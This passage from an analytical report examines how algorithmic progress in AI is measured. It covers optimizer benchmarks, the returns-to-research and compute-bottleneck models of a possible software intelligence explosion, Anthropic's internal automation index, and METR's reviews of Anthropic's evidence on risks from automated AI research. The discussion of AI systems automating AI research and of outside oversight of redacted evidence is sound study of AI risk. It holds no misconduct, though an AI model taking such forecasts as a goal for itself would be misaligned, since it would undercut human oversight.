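*Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025), another comparison with extensive tuning and open code, found that the optimizers AdEMAMix and MARS did better than Muon. Wen and colleagues thought this was mostly because its tests used small batches, so the model processed less text before each adjustment. But *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (2026), a paper on results from the AlgoPerf competition, notes that AdEMAMix and MARS also did particularly well with large batches in the benchmarking study.

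The ranking can also change with the resource being measured. In small tests, *When Does Muon Actually Win* (2026) found that AdamW was ahead of Muon on language models by training time, because Muon's own calculations took up more than half the time in its runs. Muon also lost more performance than AdamW when the researchers picked settings at random. A dataset of compute-equivalent gains would not show either disadvantage.

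These studies would still be valuable in such a dataset, because their open records let others recalculate the results in a common unit. They also show that a gain can remain uncertain even after several careful teams have measured it. The teams studied the same replaceable component, but they disagree on whether its gain is closer to 1.1x or 1.9x, and on whether the gain shrinks as models grow. Nobody has tested most other methods nearly as thoroughly.

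### What a better experiment would cost

A better study would test many methods at several sizes and tune each one properly. Its total compute would be roughly:

methods × tuning runs per method × the sum, over all model sizes, of FLOP per run

The last term grows very quickly. At 20 tokens per parameter, training a model with N parameters takes about 6 × N × 20N = 120N² FLOP, so a model ten times larger takes 100 times as much compute. The table gives the cost of testing ten methods with 20 tuning runs each, assuming H100s at 40% utilisation and $2 per hour:

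| Parameters | FLOP per run | Cost per run | Cost of 200 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 million | 2 × 10^18 | $3 | $570 |
| 1.2 billion | 1.7 × 10^20 | $240 | $48,000 |
| 7 billion | 5.9 × 10^21 | $8,200 | $1.6 million |
| 30 billion | 1.1 × 10^23 | $150,000 | $30 million |

The full study would take about 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP and cost around $32 million, almost all of it for the largest size. Twenty tuning runs is not excessive. Wen and colleagues adjusted eight settings for AdamW, one at a time, and repeated the process until no change noticeably reduced the error. With four alternatives for each setting, a single pass would take 32 runs.

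Researchers could save most of the money by tuning only the small models and predicting the best settings for the large ones. With full tuning at the two smallest sizes, three runs per method at 7 billion parameters and one at 30 billion, the cost falls to about $1.8 million. Wen and colleagues tested this approach for AdamW at 1.2 billion parameters, and the predicted settings came within 0.003 of the best error they found. But they were extrapolating only from 520 million parameters. Extrapolating from 1.2 billion to 30 billion would be much riskier, and a bad prediction for one method would look like a real difference in efficiency.

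Shorter tuning runs are another option. Gundlach and colleagues tested eight learning rates at each size with 5% of the usual data, so the search used less than half the compute of one full run. But the best learning rate can depend on how long training lasts.

Testing how methods interact would cost more. Ten methods, each either on or off, have 1,024 possible combinations. One run of each combination would cost about $250,000 at 1.2 billion parameters and more than $150 million at 30 billion. A sensible compromise would be to test all the combinations in small models and only a few in large ones, such as all the new methods together and all but one of them.

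A university group could probably afford the experiments up to 1.2 billion parameters, and a well-funded institute could afford the $1.8 million version. Even the $32 million version would be a minor expense for a leading developer, at less than 1% of what OpenAI is estimated to have spent on R&D compute in 2024. These companies have to compare methods at several model sizes before committing to a large training run, so they probably already have many of these results.

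## How sparse data limit forecasts of AI progress

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra forecast when AI might become capable enough to transform the economy. She used biological comparisons, such as how much computation a human brain performs, to estimate the training compute such a system would need, and then estimated when a developer could afford it. Her median date was around 2050. According to Epoch AI, the writer Scott Alexander has since argued that her median may have been more than a decade too late because she assumed too little algorithmic progress. Her latest estimate is probably in the 2030s.

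A simplified example shows how much this assumption matters. Suppose a capability needs a million times more effective compute than developers have now, and training compute grows 1.5-fold a year. Developers would reach that level in about 21 years if efficiency improved 1.3-fold a year, 9 years if threefold, and 5 years if tenfold. Cotra had lowered her estimate of progress partly because models may improve faster on benchmarks than at useful work. Her concern was reasonable, but nobody had the data to determine how large the reduction should be.

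Forecasters also need the rate of algorithmic progress to judge what would happen if AI systems could do all the work of AI researchers. Better algorithms would let a developer run more of these systems on the same chips, and the extra systems would look for further improvements. Progress might then keep accelerating without more chips, which researchers call a software intelligence explosion. But new ideas get harder to find, so progress could slow instead.

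### Estimating the returns to research

The returns to research, r, show which effect is stronger. Successive doublings of efficiency take less and less time if r is above 1, and more and more if it is below 1. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson suppose that AI takes over research and efficiency first doubles in a month. If r is 0.7, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. If r is 3, they take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

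Most estimates of r use a model that the economist Charles Jones developed for whole economies:

gA = θ × F^λ / A^β

A is algorithmic efficiency, gA is its growth rate, F is research effort, and θ is a constant. λ describes how much extra effort helps, and β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If gA is constant, F^λ and A^β must grow at the same rate, so λ times the growth rate of F equals β times gA. The returns to research, λ/β, therefore equal the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort.

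Research effort depends on both compute, K, and labour, L. If e is the weight on compute, the formula becomes:

r = gA / (e gK + (1 − e) gL)

In November 2025, researchers at Epoch AI filled in this formula mostly with figures for OpenAI. Each growth rate is the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor, so a threefold yearly gain is 1.1.

| Input | Value | What they used | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
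| Growth of efficiency, gA | 1.1 (3x a year) | Estimates from released language models | Could be several times too low or too high |
| Growth of research compute, gK | 1.3 (3.7x a year) | OpenAI's yearly spending on compute | Measures dollars, not operations |
| Growth of research labour, gL | 0.85 (2.3x a year) | OpenAI's staff numbers | Includes people who do no research |
| Weight on compute, e | 0.67 | Compute's share of research spending | Comes from one company's 2024 budget |

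These values give r = 1.1/1.15, or about 0.96, just below the dividing line. Anson Ho's more recent guess for Epoch AI, that efficiency improves tenfold a year, raises gA to 2.3 and r to 2.0. Each doubling would then take 29% less time than the one before, rather than 3% more as it would with r at 0.96.

Both results assume that research compute grows along with the number of AI researchers. If the number of chips is fixed, only labour grows. In the simplest version of the model, r must then be multiplied by 1 − e, which cuts it by about two-thirds:

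| Growth of efficiency | r | r with fixed compute | Each doubling with fixed compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x a year | 0.96 | 0.32 | 64% longer than the last |
| 10x a year | 2.0 | 0.66 | 13% longer than the last |

The last column assumes that λ is 1, so that doubling both inputs doubles the rate at which researchers make progress. Progress slows in both rows, but much more in the first. If the first doubling took a month, efficiency would rise about 20-fold in a year in the first row and about 220-fold in the second. Ho's 80% range for efficiency growth, 2x to 50x a year, gives values of r from 0.2 to 1.1 when compute is fixed, so we can't tell from it whether progress would slow down.

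The estimate of r also depends on the other inputs. Barnett found that the computing performance a dollar buys has grown about 1.3-fold a year. If OpenAI's chips improved at that rate, its compute grew faster than its spending, and r falls from 0.96 to 0.83. But if its research staff grew only 1.6-fold a year while the whole company grew 2.3-fold, r rises from 0.96 to 1.07. Either correction could be right.

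The weight on compute comes from reports that OpenAI spent $1 billion on research compute and $700 million on salaries in 2024, which makes compute's share 59%. Including equity pay and other R&D costs, and counting only research staff, raises the share to about 75%. The weight used is midway between the two. Raising it from 59% to 75% hardly changes r itself but lowers r with fixed compute from 0.40 to 0.23. Using spending shares as weights also assumes that OpenAI could buy as much of each input as it wanted at the market price. A company waiting for chips would spend less on compute than compute's value to research would justify.

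OpenAI also uses ideas from universities and other companies, but the formula leaves out their work. If research effort outside the leading companies has grown more slowly than inside them, including it would raise r. Counting published papers instead of one company's staff covers more of this work but still leaves some out. For example, language models use residual connections, which owe a lot to computer vision research that a count of language papers would miss.

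Central estimates of r based on paper counts are above 1 for language models, computer vision and reinforcement learning. For computer vision, Forethought cites a median of 1.4 and a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4. Estimates for other kinds of software range from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. The chess data are unusually good because ratings track programs' strength each year. For language models, researchers have only an average growth rate, so they must assume steady progress.

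Eth and Davidson estimate that r is about 1 to 4 today. They raised their estimate partly to account for post-training and for new abilities that efficiency figures don't include, each of which they thought might double r. They then lowered the range to 0.5 to 2 for a world with fixed hardware. These adjustments are reasonable guesses, but each is larger than the gap between the 0.96 estimate and the dividing line.

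More fundamentally, researchers may not have produced all the gains attributed to them in the formula. If the advantage of Transformers grew as training runs got larger, as experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest, some measured progress came from buying more chips. In his newsletter for Epoch AI, Ho argues that existing models therefore overstate what research effort alone can achieve. This dependence on scale makes an explosion look less likely, although faster measured progress makes it look more likely. After weighing both, Ho considers an explosion less likely than he did before, but still possible.

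### Whether labour can replace compute

Cutting r by two-thirds assumes that labour can replace compute to a moderate degree. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates this elasticity of substitution, σ, from how companies responded to prices. If compute gets 1% cheaper relative to wages, companies use about σ% more compute per worker. If σ is above 1, enough AI researchers could make up for a shortage of chips. If σ is below 1, progress with fixed compute hits a ceiling, unless ideas get easier to find over time.

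One estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labor in AI research, required data on compute, staff, wages and compute prices for every company and year. The data run through 2024, starting in 2014 for DeepMind, 2016 for OpenAI, 2022 for Anthropic and 2023 for DeepSeek. Those years add up to 25 observations, although the regressions use 27.

Hardly any of these numbers came directly from the companies. Whitfill and Wu took staff numbers from PitchBook, a business database that doesn't separate researchers from other employees. For training compute, they added up Epoch AI's estimates for the notable models each company released in a year. If a company released no major model, they repeated the previous year's figure. They got average pay from financial statements for DeepMind until 2023 and for OpenAI from 2016 to 2018, and filled in the rest from job advertisements,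 salary websites and news reports. For compute prices, they used cloud rental rates for the chips they thought each company was using.

They had no data series for research compute. According to a press report, OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, so they applied that ratio to all four companies in every year. They call this their coarsest variable. Epoch AI later estimated that OpenAI spent about nine dollars on other R&D compute that year for every dollar spent on final training runs, a ratio 27 times as high. Part of the difference comes from what each source counts as training. A constant error in the ratio would not affect the estimate of σ in their first model, but a ratio that changed over time would.

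The first model treats compute and labour as the two inputs. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies used much more of it per worker, so the estimate of σ was 2.58, which suggested that labour was a good substitute for compute. The second model assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest training runs. If the price of compute halves while the largest run becomes four times bigger, an experiment of that size costs twice as much. Companies kept spending more on compute even as these experiments got more expensive, which suggests that they needed the experiments. In this model, the estimate of σ was −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

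| Data or method | σ with compute as the input | σ with large experiments as the input |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to correct for bias | 2.77 | 0.13 |

The first model's finding that labour can replace compute depends on early data and on one way of calculating compute prices. Calculating the prices differently lowers σ to 0.89, which is below the dividing line of 1 but too close to tell apart from it. The estimate for 2020 onwards is also within one standard error of 1. Whitfill and Wu write that their checks left both models' conclusions qualitatively the same, but that isn't quite true of this one.

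The second model has a worse problem. Its regression explains research compute per worker partly by training compute, but the research compute figure is always exactly a third of the training compute figure. Once training compute is included, only the number of workers is left to explain. The estimate of −0.10 therefore shows that staff numbers hardly followed relative prices, and is not independent evidence of how many large experiments the companies ran. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that they in effect assume a constant number of these experiments, and that this could make the second estimate badly wrong.

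They give one reason to doubt the first model too: if it were correct, adding training compute to the regression shouldn't have changed σ. But adding a control that duplicates the variable under study could change σ even if the model were correct. A yearly record of actual research compute from even one of the companies would be more useful than another regression on these data.

### The dispute over compute bottlenecks

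People who expect a compute bottleneck argue that AI research is experimental. Thousands of automated researchers could propose new methods, but they would still have to train models to find out which ones work. Designing experiments better would save some compute, but after that, each new idea would need more compute than the last. Ho cites Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5 and said that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Other methods work only on larger models. Training a model as small as GPT-2 to reason, for example, would probably have been a waste of time.

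Other industries provide a rough guide to how strong the bottleneck might be. One study of American manufacturing estimated the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital, σ, at 0.7. This gives ρ = (σ − 1)/σ a value of about −0.4. When ρ is negative, even unlimited labour can raise the rate of progress to at most w^(1/ρ) times the original rate, where w is the weight on compute. Davidson calculates these maximums in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), giving compute and labour equal weight. The last column below repeats his calculation with the compute weight of 0.67 from OpenAI's budget.

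| ρ | Maximum speed-up, equal weights | Maximum speed-up, weight of 0.67 on compute |
|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 6x | 2.7x |
| −0.2 | 32x | 7.4x |
| −0.1 | 1,024x | 55x |

Davidson thinks a maximum speedup below 10x is implausible, because unlimited brilliant researchers could improve every part of the process, run smaller experiments and stop bad ones early. He therefore puts ρ between −0.2 and 0. Because he starts from the speedup he finds plausible, a higher weight on compute would move his estimate of ρ closer to zero without changing his conclusion. For anyone who starts from economists' estimates of ρ, the higher weight would give a much lower maximum.

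He has good reasons not to rely on those economic estimates. They come from cases in which the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, while automated research could change it by a factor of thousands. They also measure the effect of having more workers, not smarter or faster ones. In a survey he cites, eight AI researchers estimated how much faster progress would be if every researcher were as good as the best at their company, and their median answer was six times. Long-run estimates of ρ also tend to be closer to zero, because companies find new ways to use abundant labour over time, and fast AI systems might reorganise research in days.

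Davidson's best argument is that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Sceptics can reply that researchers need experiments close to the size of the latest models, and that these won't need less compute if developers use the efficiency gains to build more capable models. Davidson answers that for ten years, training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world can run fewer near-frontier experiments than before. If those experiments were essential, algorithmic progress should have slowed.

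The available data can't support that answer, because estimates of algorithmic progress are too uncertain to show whether it slowed, sped up or stayed the same over those ten years. Growing training runs may also have made existing methods look better, which would hide a slowdown in finding new ones. Eth and Davidson accept that researchers may have found easy improvements each time chips allowed a larger model. With a fixed number of chips, that source would run out.

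Long training runs could slow progress too, even if experiments didn't. Developers currently train a leading model for months before they can use it to build the next one. Forethought suggests they could use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training. A 30-fold gain, for example, could cut training time to a third and still leave a tenfold gain for a better model. Forethought expects training time to delay an intelligence explosion but not prevent it.

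The two sides differ less in their forecasts than in their arguments. Davidson gives a 10–40% chance that effective training compute will rise at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware. Ho, who expects strong bottlenecks, gives about 15% to a similar outcome. Both estimates are personal judgements, and each man could defend a quite different one with the same evidence.

### Trials that allot compute at random

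If a company gives more compute to its best teams, the teams with more compute will discover more, whether or not the compute helped. Researchers could avoid this problem by running trials that assign compute at random. The Epoch AI researchers who estimated r proposed such a trial, and Whitfill and Wu plan to run randomised trials to measure σ.

Suppose 60 small teams spent three months trying to reduce the compute needed to train a model, and half of them, chosen at random, got ten times as much compute for their work. If the weight on compute is 0.67, the teams with more compute should make about 4.7 times as much progress (10^0.67). If it is 0.33, they should make about 2.1 times as much. To estimate σ, the organisers would also have to vary the number of people on each team, because they would need to see whether extra people help more when compute is plentiful.

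The results of a three-month trial would be noisy, since a few discoveries may account for most progress and the trial would probably produce none of them. It also couldn't show how researchers would adapt to scarce compute over several years. The teams would be working with small models, while the dispute is largely about methods that have to be tested in large ones. Checking whether the winning methods still worked in the largest models would take a training run of that size, which only a few companies could pay for. Even so, a trial would measure the effect of compute directly, whereas existing estimates infer it from budgets.

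### What companies measure themselves

Leading developers know, or could easily find out, most of the numbers that outsiders have to guess. They know how many chips each experiment used, which employees do research, and which methods failed. In September 2026, Anthropic began publishing some internal measurements. Globaia, an organisation that publishes charts of AI trends, describes these measurements in detail on its website.

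Anthropic divided the work of building its models into 378 kinds of task and rated every month how much of each Claude did, on a scale from 0 (no AI) to 5 (full automation). At the second-highest level, Claude takes a general request and does most of the task, and a person approves the result. The share of work at that level rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August, and none of the work was fully automated.

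Claude rated the tasks, and Anthropic compared its ratings with those of staff. The two sets of ratings matched exactly 59% of the time and were within one level of each other 97% of the time. Two employees rating the same task agreed exactly only 35% of the time, so the categories can be interpreted in quite different ways. The level of the index is therefore less reliable than its rise, provided that the ratings didn't become more generous as Claude changed.

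The index measures who does the work, not how much faster the work gets done. If the tasks that Claude led had taken up 26% of researchers' time and now took none, researchers would work about 1.35 times as fast. The real figure could be higher, because Claude also helped with most other tasks, or lower, because people still have to check its work.

Counting code has a similar problem. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, points out that this doesn't mean eight times as much research, because coding is only part of the job. Suppose coding took half of researchers' time and each project needed a fixed amount of code. Even if AI wrote all the code instantly, researchers would produce only twice as much research and twice as much code. An eightfold increase therefore suggests that they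 are using more code per project, and the extra code may be worth much less. Kwa notes that some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions.

Another of Anthropic's measurements is closer to what researchers need. The company calculated that 6% of its R&D compute went to safety during one week in July 2026, which required classifying its computing jobs by purpose. So it could probably also separate final training runs from experiments, and researchers could then replace the assumed ratio of one-third in Whitfill and Wu's data with a measured one.

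### Reviews of evidence the public cannot see

Companies could also show their data to an outside reviewer without publishing them. Eth and Davidson recommend that developers measure their algorithmic progress continuously and disclose it to trusted third parties. METR, which measures AI systems' time horizons, has reviewed internal evidence from Anthropic several times.

In May 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion, mainly because of later evidence that included its own tests of the model, but found the published evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR criticised for its small sample, framing and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*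 adds that Anthropic's case drew substantially on internal tests and monitoring that the company hadn't made public. A reader with only the published report could not have found all these weaknesses or corrected for them.

In a much more extensive review from August to October 2026, METR staff studied Anthropic's data on training, compute and unreleased models, and interviewed its researchers. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), they concluded on 5 November that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. They were confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. They attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, but were very uncertain about this estimate.

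The main statistical evidence was a combined benchmark score for Anthropic's models. According to Globaia, the score rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year afterwards, which is 1.9 times as fast (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic had earlier published a figure of 1.7, and METR's was higher mainly because it included newer models that Anthropic hadn't released. Adding other companies' models lowered the figure to 1.4. That could be the better estimate if Anthropic was just catching up with its rivals, or too low if rivals had tuned their earlier models to these benchmarks.

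METR also pointed out that the benchmarks may exaggerate the improvement because they cover tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. It gave little weight to informal polls in which employees said the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. Someone who works faster on their own tasks may still have to wait for chips, colleagues or experimental results.

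Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. This included METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. In its published report, METR concluded that it had seen no sign of a major bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data over the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about bottlenecks several times during the review and wasn't confident in that conclusion. The evidence most relevant to the dispute between Davidson and his critics may therefore exist, but outsiders can't examine it.

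Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that revealing what was driving the speed-up would expose commercially sensitive information and help other developers go faster, but acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. As with secrecy about training compute, his argument is much stronger for withholding particular methods than for withholding aggregate figures, such as the share of compute that goes to experiments.

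Outside review can still correct what a company publishes. METR compared the public and private versions of a risk report Anthropic issued in August and found that the public version understated how much progress was accelerating, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

Forecasters quickly used METR's result, even though they couldn't check it. In a 10 November update from the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, six forecasters put METR's estimate into their model. They took the speed-up from AI alone to be about 1.7 times, or 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8). All six now expect an AI system that can match the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027. Three months earlier, even the one who expected the fastest progress had given less than a 4% chance to a pace like the one METR reported.

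The forecast for 2027 depends on whether each improvement in AI makes the next one come faster. Globaia notes that a single jump in speed would fit METR's data equally well. If the new pace held steady after such a jump, 2027 would bring about two years' worth of progress at the old rate. If improvements kept speeding each other up, the AI Futures model gives four to five years' worth. Another year of benchmark scores might distinguish the two, but most of that progress would have happened by then. Records of how much compute and labour went into each improvement could help to distinguish them sooner.
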